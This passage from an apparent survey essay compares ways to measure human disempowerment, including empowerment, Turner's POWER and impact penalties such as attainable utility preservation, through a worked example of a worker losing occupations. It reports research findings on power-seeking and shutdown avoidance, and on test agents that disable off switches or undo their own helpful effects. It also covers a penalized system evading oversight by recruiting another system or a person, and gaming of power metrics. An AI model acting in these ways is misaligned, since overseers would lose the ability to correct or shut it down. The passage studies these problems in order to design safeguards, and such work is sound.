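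So people can lose empowerment without losing any particular option, if it becomes harder to find out what determines the results of their actions. Measuring this loss is one way to quantify the problem Bales raises, that the world might become too complicated for people to steer. The ten firms could cause such a loss just by keeping their plans secret, and an erratic market could cause one too.

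### Agents that get in one another's way

The alternative to averaging other agents out is to treat their actions as inputs too. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv do this for two agents who share an environment. They ask how much information the agents' actions can carry into the environment's next state, both together and separately.

One of their examples works like a staircase light with a switch at each end. The light changes only if exactly one person flips a switch. If you know what the other person is going to do, you control the light completely and have 1 bit. If the other person flips at random and you can't see it, you have no control, because your flip is as likely to undo theirs as to have an effect. The light can carry only 1 bit in total, so the more one person's actions contribute, the less the other's can. That bit can be divided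 in many ways, depending on how each person behaves and what they know about each other. One person can therefore lose control of the light just because the other became less predictable.

Capdepuy and colleagues also find that two agents who coordinate can sometimes do more than two who choose independently. If the outcome is how many of the two acted, independent choices can carry at most 1.5 bits, while coordinated ones can carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The gain here is small, and in their numerical searches coordination never more than doubled the total. But because coordination can add to the total, we can't work out what a group can do by calculating each member's empowerment separately and adding them up.

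Losses that no single agent causes are easier to find when there are more agents. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, had already placed up to about a hundred randomly moving agents on a grid where no two could occupy the same square. The agents' empowerment was highest at a middling density. It fell as the grid filled up because each agent was more often surrounded by others, though none was trying to trap another and no single agent was responsible for the crowding.

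Empowerment was also low when the grid was nearly empty, although agents could move wherever they liked. Their sensors detected only how many other agents were nearby, so an agent on its own couldn't perceive any effect of moving. A low score can therefore mean that an agent can't perceive the effects of its actions, and anyone using empowerment to track what happens to people would have to rule this out.

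*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent its own channel and treats the other agents' actions as noise in it. One simulation models a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' heading. Empowerment here is each agent's capacity to influence its own heading. As the flock lines up, average empowerment falls steadily. When each agent instead steers to keep its own empowerment high, the average stays much higher and the flock settles into two streams going in opposite directions. The decline in the ordinary flock is close to a small-scale case of agentless disempowerment, since every agent loses control because they all tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading.

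The same paper simulates two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each trying to maximise its own empowerment. If one is much stronger, it tends to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. An observer can easily tell that the stronger pendulum is responsible by looking at the tendon and the motors, but not from the weaker pendulum's empowerment score.

This approach does keep some of the information that averaging discards. Leaving out the matrices, the noise that agent n has to contend with is

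$$N_n = N_0 + \sum_{m \neq n} N_{m \to n},$$

where N₀ is the error in the agent's own sensor and N_{m→n} is the interference from agent m. Before adding up the terms, a modeller could inspect them to see who interferes most with whom. They don't translate directly into shares of the lost bits, though, because empowerment depends on a logarithm of the total. They also cover only the part of each agent's behaviour that the model treats as an action. In the flock, the tendency to turn towards one's neighbours belongs to the environment dynamics and only the extra steering counts as action, so the sum leaves out the very habit that lines up the flock.

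### Influence over things nobody wants

So far, a fall in empowerment has been a stand-in for a loss that the worker would care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues investigate how far it can be trusted as one. They suppose that a person has one goal out of N candidates and pursues it over a fixed number of steps, while an observer who doesn't know the goal watches what happens. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ, which is the sequence of states that results. It measures how much the observer could learn about what the person was after. Their main theorem places it in a chain:

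$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A_h \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}_h(s).$$

The rightmost quantity, empowerment, is the most information that the person's actions could carry into the trajectory. The quantity to its left is the information they do carry when she acts as she normally would. It can't be larger than empowerment, because her normal behaviour is one of the options that empowerment maximises over. Goal revelation can't be larger than this second quantity, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

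The left-hand end, B(s), is a floor that depends on how often she would get what she was pursuing. If no trajectory satisfies two goals at once, the observer can guess that her goal was whatever she ended up with. This guess is right at least as often as she succeeds, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts that success rate into a minimum amount of information. In the simplest case, where all goals are equally likely and P is her average chance of failing, the floor is

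$$B = \log_2 N - h(P) - P\log_2(N-1),$$

where h(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability P. The floor is zero if she does no better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take their measure of success from an account of human power in terms of capabilities, which also has applications to groups.

For the worker, all four quantities start at 3 bits if each of the eight occupations is a possible goal. After the six occupations close, she would fail to reach six of those eight goals. Empowerment falls to 1 bit and the floor to about 0.08 bits. Goal revelation falls to between 0.54 and 1 bit, depending on which job each unsuccessful application leads to. All four quantities fall, but the amounts left differ greatly, and none of them indicates who, if anyone, caused the loss.

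They can disagree much more than this. In one of the paper's constructed environments, a person has three steps to enter one of four rooms. There is also a board of seven switches, which has no effect on whether she can reach a room. Under one policy, the robot blocks the doors but leaves the switches working. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories and an empowerment of 9 bits, though she can't reach any of the rooms. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the switches and leaves the doors working. She can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories and about 3.7 bits, and she is certain to reach whichever room she wants. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore block the doors. The difference in empowerment between the two policies grows without limit as switches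 or steps are added.

Goal revelation gets this case right, since an observer who watches someone flip irrelevant switches learns nothing about which room she wanted. It fails if someone rewires the controls. Suppose there are two goals, and the controls deliver the one she is pursuing 90 per cent of the time and neither the rest of the time. If the wires are then swapped, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, she never gets what she wants. An observer can still infer her goal just as well, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment doesn't change either, because a channel's capacity is the same however we label its inputs.

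The person in the rewired case may have lost very little, since she can press the other button as soon as she realises what has happened. Her success rate therefore depends on a model of how she behaves as well as on what the world allows. But she can adapt only if she finds out about the change and the wiring stays the same for long enough. If institutions changed faster than people could learn what their votes or job applications now led to, their empowerment could stay high without being of much use to them.

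Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built both cases to show that such failures are possible, so the cases aren't evidence of how often they happen. They also simulated 50,000 randomly generated states in which every outcome is a possible goal and no interface is scrambled. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, and 85 per cent of that was goal revelation. The two rankings of states were fairly similar, but they agreed on the best state only 57.8 per cent of the time. Since these environments exclude both kinds of failure, agreement could easily be worse elsewhere.

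### A loss that raises the score

The switchboard case is the more worrying one for people whose options are disappearing, and it can arise without a robot that maximises anything. Suppose that, while the six occupations are closing, each of the remaining two starts to offer 16 ways of customising an employee profile. If the modeller counts each combination of job and profile as a separate outcome, the worker can now reach 32 outcomes, and her empowerment has risen from 3 bits to 5. More generally, people's measured empowerment could rise while they lose their say over work and government, if they gain enough settings to adjust. No one would have to plan this, because firms add features for ordinary commercial reasons.

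The modeller could leave out employee profiles and measure only the worker's control over her occupation. This would bring the score back to 1 bit and is probably what a sensible modeller would do, but it means deciding in advance what matters to people. Klyubin and colleagues thought the greatest strength of empowerment was that nobody had to assign meaning to an agent's states from outside. This looks more like a weakness in a measure of human disempowerment.

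A fall in empowerment can also be misleading. If someone unblocks the doors and freezes the switches, the person's score drops from 9 bits to 3.7, even though she can now do everything she wants.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a way to monitor the users of a deployed system that stays closer to what people are after. It requires two figures from records of past use: the share of attempts in which people got what they were pursuing, P̄, and the average number of goals that each attempt satisfied, intended or not, K̄. Dividing K̄ by N gives the success rate to expect by chance. The gap between the two rates sets a minimum for goal revelation:

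$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

For a population of workers like ours, with all eight occupations equally common as goals, this minimum is 3 bits before the closures and about 0.08 bits afterwards. The calculation does not depend on finding an agent who caused the loss, and someone could repeat it every year. The paper presents it as one way to track gradual disempowerment, but advises against training a system on it, because a measurement becomes unreliable when a system is rewarded for its score on it.

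The measure is also hard to use for slow losses, because records show only the goals people pursued, and people tend to stop pursuing what they can't get. If workers give up applying to the six closed occupations, every remaining application succeeds. An analyst who kept N at eight would then get 3 bits, the same as before the occupations closed. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that all eight goals are equally likely, and they no longer are. Official unemployment figures similarly leave out people who have stopped looking for work. A gradual decline adds to the problem because it gives people time to give up their goals. An analyst would have to ask people what they would have wanted, or keep using the goals they had at the start.

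### How much of the charge applies

Measuring empowerment requires an affected agent, whose actions are the channel's input, but not an agent held responsible for the effect. The first premise of the charge is that the measures describe change relative to a designated agent. This is true of empowerment only if that agent is the worker and someone compares two of her scores.

The next premise, that a measure counts as disempowerment only what the designated agent's action brings about, is false of empowerment. The definition does concern what an agent's actions can bring about, and the 2013 introduction *Empowerment* specifies that the probabilities must be causal, meaning that we imagine setting the agent's action to one value or another and ask what would follow. But in this example we set only the worker's actions. The formula makes no causal claim about the firms, the customers or anyone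 else who might have reduced what her actions can do, so her score falls whether or not anyone is to blame. The premise that agentless losses have no responsible agent may well be true of version C, but it gives no reason for empowerment to leave the loss out.

To attribute a loss of empowerment to another agent, someone must vary that agent's policy and compare the results. In version A, the worker has 1 bit under the policy that the firm's system follows and would have 3 bits under a policy of keeping entry open, so the comparison attributes the 2-bit loss to the system. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* similarly compares an assistant's policy with a reference policy, but it uses the mutual information under people's actual behaviour instead of the maximum. In version C, varying one system's policy does not change the worker's score, even though the score has still fallen by 2 bits.

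## POWER: the average of what an agent could achieve

Empowerment leaves out what people want, so the worker's score could rise when her two remaining jobs started to offer employee profiles. POWER, the measure from Turner and colleagues, includes goals by averaging over many of them, so nobody has to know which one the agent has.

### From one goal to an average

For a single goal, represented by a reward function R, the *optimal value* V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total reward that any policy can collect on average, starting from state s. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

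The modeller then averages the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions. This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't do anything about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because a more patient agent adds up more and more of the future. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) to fix the first defect and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to fix the second, which turns the total into a weighted average reward per step:

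$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

To apply this to the worker, let each of k occupations be a state that she can reach in one step and then stay in for as long as she likes. Give each occupation an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Her best policy is always to go to the occupation with the highest reward and stay there. The normalisation cancels the discounting, so her POWER is just the expected value of the highest of k random numbers. The chance that all k are below x is x^k, so

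$$\text{POWER}=\int_0^1 (1-x^k)\,dx=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Her POWER falls from 8/9, or about 0.889, to 2/3. As with empowerment, the fall is the same in versions A, B and C.

### How large the loss looks

| Occupations open | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.889 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

Halving the number of occupations always lowers empowerment by one bit, but it lowers POWER more when there are fewer to begin with. Going from eight to four lowers POWER by 0.089, and going from four to two lowers it by 0.133. This seems reasonable for someone who needs only one good job, since the best of eight is usually not much better than the best of four. But it also means that POWER falls slowly at first when options are lost gradually. If the eight occupations close one at a time, the first closure lowers the worker's POWER by only 0.014, and the seventh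 lowers it by 0.167. Going from 1,000 occupations to 500 lowers it by about 0.001.

With only one occupation left, the worker has no choice but still scores 0.5, because a job she did not choose is worth 0.5 to her on average. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, requires a measure of power to reflect how an agent steers outcomes rather than its luck, and rejects POWER partly for this reason. The 0.5 is close to what Barry calls luck, which is what you would get without trying. If we subtract it, the worker's score falls from 0.389 to 0.167, a loss of 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the subtraction. Differences in POWER are safer to report than percentages because the subtraction does not change them.

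### What POWER adds to empowerment

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives more sensible results than empowerment in several small environments. One of their objections is that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one environment, the empowerment score depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

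Another complaint is that the usual version of empowerment counts only the end points an agent can reach. Suppose the worker takes one of two training courses for a year and then one of two jobs for good. In one town, each course leads to a different job. In another, either course qualifies her for either job. In both towns she can reach two courses after one step and two jobs after two, so her empowerment is 1 bit at both horizons. But she can always have both the course and the job she prefers only in the second town. With γ = 0.5 and independent uniform rewards, her POWER is about 0.62 in the first town and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could repair empowerment by counting whole trajectories instead of end points.

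POWER also depends on whether people can keep what they reach. Suppose the worker has a secure job and can switch to a second one, but the second always ends after one period and returns her to the first. Her empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon, just as if both jobs were secure. Her POWER is lower than the usual 2/3 and approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as she becomes more patient. A shift from permanent to temporary work could therefore reduce people's POWER even if every occupation stayed open.

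The larger difference is in how the measures treat goals. If the modeller gives all 32 combinations of job and profile independent rewards, the worker's POWER rises to 32/33, so the problem with employee profiles remains. But if the reward depends only on the job, her POWER stays at 2/3 however many profiles there are. The modeller can therefore use D to express what matters without deleting anything from the description of the world.

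The choice of D therefore matters, as shown by an example in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad takes an environment in which an agent can be shut down and replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The states might differ only in harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad uses this against an argument about AI systems, but it is at least as troubling for a measure of human power, because people confined permanently to a rich enough virtual world could have more POWER than they do now. Thorstad anticipates the reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. That is a good reason not to give every state an independent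 reward, but then someone has to decide which differences people care about.

### When the choice of goals matters less

To avoid distributions over goals, Oberman starts from the set of futures that an agent can bring about. A future records how much time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. If the set in one situation contains the set in another, the agent can do at least as well in the first situation, whatever its goal. Any measure that never falls when an agent gains futures must then rank the first situation at least as high. Closing six of the worker's eight occupations, with no other change, only removes futures. So the claim that she has lost power doesn't depend on D, although the size of the loss does.

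Most real changes remove some options and add others, so whether there has been a loss can depend on the reward distribution. Suppose chance assigns the worker to one of the eight occupations, but she can influence the odds in one of two ways. Under the first rule, she can veto one occupation and gets each of the others with probability 1/7. Under the second, she can favour one occupation, getting it with probability 3/10 and each of the others with probability 1/10. If she would be happy with anything except one job, the veto always satisfies her, while the second rule does so with probability 9/10. If only one job will do, she gets it with probability 1/7 under the first rule and 3/10 under the second. With uniform rewards, the second rule gives slightly more POWER, 0.578 against 0.556.

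Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a pair of choices like this to prove that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals would choose. For people, this means that replacing one rule with the other would empower some and disempower others, even though an average over D might show a small gain for everyone.

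### Drift inside the model and changes to the model

Turner and colleagues let the agent's state and the reward function vary but hold the environment dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), fixed. If the state includes the level of demand for each occupation, the shift in version C is a move from a state with more POWER to one with less, whether or not anyone caused it.

However, a loss that is certain to come lowers POWER in advance. Suppose that the worker can change jobs every year, and that six of the eight occupations will close in m years whatever she does. She can have the best of eight jobs until then and the best of two afterwards, so her POWER today is

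$$(1-\gamma^m)\,\tfrac{8}{9}+\gamma^m\,\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With m = 10 and γ = 0.95, this is about 0.76, so more than half of the loss is already in her score ten years early. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.69, and her score barely changes over the decade in which the occupations close. Because POWER looks ahead, it can give early warning, but someone who tracks it year by year could see a low, nearly flat line and conclude that nothing was happening. To find the loss, they would have to compare her score with what it would be without the closures.

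Losses that people can easily reverse also barely lower POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. If a year's retraining, counted as one step, were certain to restore the worker's original situation, and she could return to her reduced one just as easily, the POWER of the two situations would differ by at most 0.05 with γ = 0.95. A large drop in a patient agent's POWER therefore suggests that the loss is hard to undo.

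If the firms change their policies and the modeller has absorbed those policies into p, the worker hasn't moved to a new state of the old process. She is in a new process with a different rule, p′. The natural measure of her loss is

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma\mid p)-\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma\mid p'),$$

which is 2/9 in versions A and B if p′ keeps the six occupations closed. Nothing in the definition prevents this comparison, but it requires a second model, and the modeller has to use the same D in both, even if people have since given up on the closed occupations. A modeller could also add the firms' hiring policies to the description of the state, and then the same events would be movement within one process. So whether a loss counts as drift or as a change in the rules depends on how someone drew up the model. It isn't evidence about whether an agent was responsible.

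### What the power-seeking theorems are about

Turner and colleagues' best-known theorems are about how agents behave, though people sometimes cite them as if they were about human disempowerment. Roughly, if one state offers a copy of all of another state's options, plus others, it has at least as much POWER under most ways of assigning rewards to states. Under further conditions on the environment, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

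Applied to the worker, these theorems suggest that she would usually do well to keep several occupations open, and they suggest the same about a firm's options. We can't use them to work out who closed the six occupations. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad stresses this gap, since an agent that seeks a better position for achieving its goals might want to use it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

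The gap is clearest in Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which includes the theorems. It opens with two imagined ways humanity could lose control of the future. In one, highly intelligent agents collude to take power and resources from people. In the other, thousands of narrow machine learning systems compete for people's attention and resources, and are difficult or impossible to uproot. The theorems help explain why the colluding agents would seek power. The narrow systems need not seek power in that sense. To measure their effect, we would have to calculate people's POWER with and without them.

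### Several players, and a total that can shrink

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a write-up of a project that Turner mentored, extends the measure to games in which everyone chooses an action at the same time. Each player i has a type t_i, which determines what they want. A strategy profile σ specifies how every player acts, given their type. Player i's POWER is the best they could do on average if everyone else kept to their part of σ:

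$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

Here f_i is the reward that player i can expect from action a_i, and σ_{−i} is how the other players behave. The definition still treats their behaviour as fixed, but gives it a separate term instead of including it in p, so we can ask how one person's POWER changes when other people act differently.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proves that their POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing their own strategy alone. This is because each player's best response earns at least as much as their actual strategy, and the actual strategies earn c in total. If someone is playing badly, their POWERs add up to more than c, because that player could do better and the others could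 also take advantage of the mistake.

In a constant-sum game, one player can lose POWER without another gaining it. Suppose two people play rock–paper–scissors for one point, which they split if they draw. If both always play rock, each has a POWER of 1, because either could switch to paper and win every time. If one of them starts to choose at random, the other's POWER drops to 0.5, since no strategy beats a random player more often than it loses. The random player's POWER is still 1. When the second player also starts to choose at random, both have a POWER of 0.5. The total has fallen from 2 to 1, and neither player ever gained POWER or won more points on average. As Stavrianos explains in a comment on the write-up, improving your own play leaves your POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'.

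Calling this disempowerment would be strange, because the players lost only the ability to exploit each other's mistakes. Games in which people want the same thing provide a better example. Two colleagues might share a reward that is 1 if both write their halves of a report themselves, 0.5 if both leave them to an AI system, and 0 if they do different things, because the halves don't fit together. While both are writing, each has a POWER of 1. If both switch to the AI system during a busy month, each has only 0.5, because going back to writing alone would earn nothing, and their total has halved. The AI system is a tool in this game and has no goals, so it has gained no POWER. The example shows that the total POWER of players with identical rewards depends on what they are doing, contrary to Stavrianos's suspicion that it always equals the best-case total. The two could restore the old arrangement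 by switching back together, but their individual scores don't account for that option.

Tarsney gives an example of shared power that is easy to lose. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that they would accept any toppings another friend asked for, so everyone has absolute power over the pizza. If they all became stubborn, they would all lose that power and no one would gain it. Tarsney adds that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

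So humans' total POWER can fall without anyone gaining. The exception is a constant-sum game that starts and ends in equilibrium, where any loss to the humans must be a gain for another player. An economy isn't a constant-sum game, and people who are still adjusting to new technology are unlikely to be in equilibrium. Adding up people's POWER can also hide losses for many behind a large gain for one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* therefore gives no weight to the power of someone who is already all-powerful, and doesn't allow gains for one person to make up for every loss to another.

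Fixing what others actually do also hides dependence on their goodwill. Oberman studies a person who follows an AI adviser's recommendations some fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts independently, and defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

Here u is the person's goal, x is the state, π is the policy the person would follow without the advice, and σ is the adviser's policy. Suppose our worker starts with all eight occupations, can switch between them at any time, and values only one. If the adviser always recommends that one, she always gets what she wants, however much she relies on the advice. But she can guarantee spending only a share 1 − ε of her time in that occupation, and this share shrinks as her reliance grows. Oberman's example is a driver who gradually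 stops checking an assistant's directions and a year later couldn't reconstruct the route alone. POWER calculated against a helpful adviser need not reflect these losses.

Oberman's measure suits one adviser better than a whole economy. Taking the worst case over ten firms would mean treating them as one organised agent, which Pettit's conditions rule out.

### Options that people can't use

The maximum in the definition of POWER assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. People could easily be disempowered by no longer knowing how to reach options that are still open. If application systems became so complicated that the worker could work out how to enter only two of her eight occupations, her POWER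 would still be 8/9, because all eight would remain open to her.

To deal with such cases, Turner and colleagues define a suboptimal version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows. Their example is an environment with five possible final states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. One that has learned to reach three of the final states scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. On this version, the worker who can find only two of her eight occupations would score 2/3, the same as if the other six had closed.

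The suboptimal version also handles the rewired controls from the discussion of empowerment. If the worker can choose between two jobs and someone secretly swaps the application forms, her POWER is still 2/3, because the optimal policy is to fill in the other form. If she goes on applying as before, she gets the worse job every time, which is worth 1/3 on average, less than she would get by choosing at random.

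This more realistic measure requires someone to specify what people would do in pursuit of each goal, including goals they have never pursued. That behaviour is hard to observe, and it changes as people learn or forget. If workers lose a skill because an AI system now does the work, the suboptimal score should fall, but it will fall only if the modeller notices the loss.

Ignoring the problem can be worse. Suppose an AI system gives the worker a remote control with a thousand unlabelled buttons, each of which would permanently bring about a different outcome. If she could make only one choice and knew what every button did, the remote would give her a POWER of 1000/1001, far more than the 2/3 she had with two occupations. In practice, it would be sensible for her to leave the remote unused and choose between her two jobs, so her suboptimal POWER would still be 2/3. A company that reported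 its users' POWER could improve the figure by adding controls that no user understood, and a system trained to maximise human POWER would have an incentive to do the same.

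## Penalties for changing what can be achieved, and why they ignore changes the agent did not cause

Empowerment and POWER measure the worker's loss but not who caused it. Attainable-utility penalties do tie a change to an agent's action. Researchers designed them for a practical problem in reinforcement learning, the method of training AI systems by rewarding them. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget about the vase in its path, so the robot has no reason to go around it. If the robot breaks the vase, that is a *side effect*, a change the task didn't require. No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changing too much.

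### How the penalties work

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues assume that the designer's chosen goal may be wrong. An agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue other goals, in case one of them turns out to be the right one. Alongside its task, the agent gets a set of n auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. For each of these, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward it could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. This is the agent's *attainable utility* for that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, the *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) penalty is

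$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

A factory robot that spills paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve, so many of the terms grow at once. The agent then maximises its task reward minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The division removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units, and λ sets the penalty's weight. An agent will still have a large effect if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

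Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small simulated worlds. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, uses states instead of goals. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already there and falls with the number of steps it needs. In an undiscounted version, only whether the agent can get there matters. If s_t is the current state and s̄_t is the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

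$$d_{RR}(s_t;\bar s_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(\bar s_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state, but then breaking a hundred vases would be penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares, where a box blocked the agent's path. Pushing the box in either direction made it impossible to restore the starting position, so agents with the simpler penalty took the shorter route and pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

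Relative reachability counts only decreases, while AUP also counts increases. Penalizing increases can discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. Disabling its off switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty on decreases alone does not discourage this. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, agents with relative reachability, or with a version of AUP that counted only decreases, disabled the switch. An agent with the full AUP penalty and the ability to plan several steps ahead did not disable it. But few people would mind an agent becoming better at pursuing the right goal, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every difference also discourages improvements.

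These formulas use the values of the agent that acts, and their usual baseline is that agent's own inaction. Both choices matter for human disempowerment, and changing one does not fix the other.

### Whose options count

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures *indexical* because they describe what the acting agent itself can attain. Suppose the firm's system in version A has eight auxiliary goals, each to keep one of the eight occupations open to the worker, with values normalised so that a goal satisfied forever is worth 1. If the system does nothing, each goal is worth 1. If it closes six occupations, it could reopen them at the next step, so each of those six goals is still worth γ to the system. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, or 0.0075 after scaling.

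The worker can't reopen anything. If we use her values instead of the system's for the eight goals of working in each occupation, six of them fall from 1 to 0 as long as the system leaves entry closed. The penalty is then 6, or 0.75 after scaling, which is a hundred times larger than with the system's values.

The system's own values could still reflect the loss in some cases. If even the system could not reverse the closure, its penalty would also be 6. But if all its auxiliary goals concerned keeping the firm's accounts in order, its penalty might be zero. Only the worker's values reliably measure the loss in version A, because only they have to fall when her options do.

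Turner has argued that this substitution should be unnecessary. Koen Holtman wrote in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020) that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seeking entities with different goals interact. Holtman was therefore looking for models with at least two players. Turner answered that it should be enough to stop an AI system from gaining much power for itself, without accounting directly for anyone else's. Version A favours Holtman's view, because the system already controlled entry to the six occupations and closing them uses that power without adding to it.

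Indexical penalties also have a known workaround, which Naiff and Goel take from work by Stuart Armstrong. A system penalized for gaining abilities can build a second system, or persuade a person, to act on its behalf. Its own attainable values then need not rise much, because they cover only what it can do itself. If the formula contained the worker's values, it would count any occupations the second system closed, provided the model could predict those closures.

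Krakovna and colleagues define such penalties in general as a weighted sum of differences in value, and the values need not be the agent's own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses other agents' values. In one of its experiments, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. An agent that cares only about itself leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second agent can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point, to −25, and raise the second's by 90, to −33. The first agent starts to return it once it gives the other's reward slightly more than a ninetieth of the weight it gives its own. A penalty based on the first agent's own options would give it little reason to return the key, since an agent that keeps the key can still do everything that requires one.

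However, someone has to supply the other agents' values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how to estimate them realistically, and they note that one agent's rewards are difficult to compare with another's. For the worker, we can stipulate the values.

Once the values are hers, it makes sense to count only decreases. Otherwise a system that opened six new occupations to her could be penalized as much as one that closed six. If six of her occupations closed and six others opened, her empowerment would still be 3 bits and her POWER would still be 8/9, but a sum of separate losses can reflect the six closures. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar criticism of empowerment, which need not change if an agent destroys one thing and puts another in its place. The calculations that follow use the worker's average loss over her eight original goals.

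### Sushi, a vase and three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues show its flaw with a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns its reward by reaching a square elsewhere in the room, and knocking the sushi off the belt on the way takes no extra time. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach. A penalty based on the starting state counts this as a loss, which the agent can avoid by taking the sushi away. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties did so when they used this baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

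The *inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the eating does not affect the penalty. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone.

They had trouble instead in an environment where the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Several of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on to break. Undoing one's own effects to get closer to the baseline is called *offsetting*. A few variants avoided it, such as undiscounted relative reachability that counted only decreases. Under that variant, taking the vase off the belt isn't penalized because it is reversible, so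 the agent has nothing to offset.

The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, an intact vase is part of the new baseline, and the agent has no reason to put it back. Agents with this baseline did well in both of Krakovna and colleagues' environments. In Turner and colleagues' own tests, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it put a rescued vase back on the belt when it used the inaction baseline. It did neither with the stepwise baseline.

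Results from gridworlds this small can also be misleading. In the sushi restaurant, the simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the starting state, produced no interference only because the agent could never restore that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

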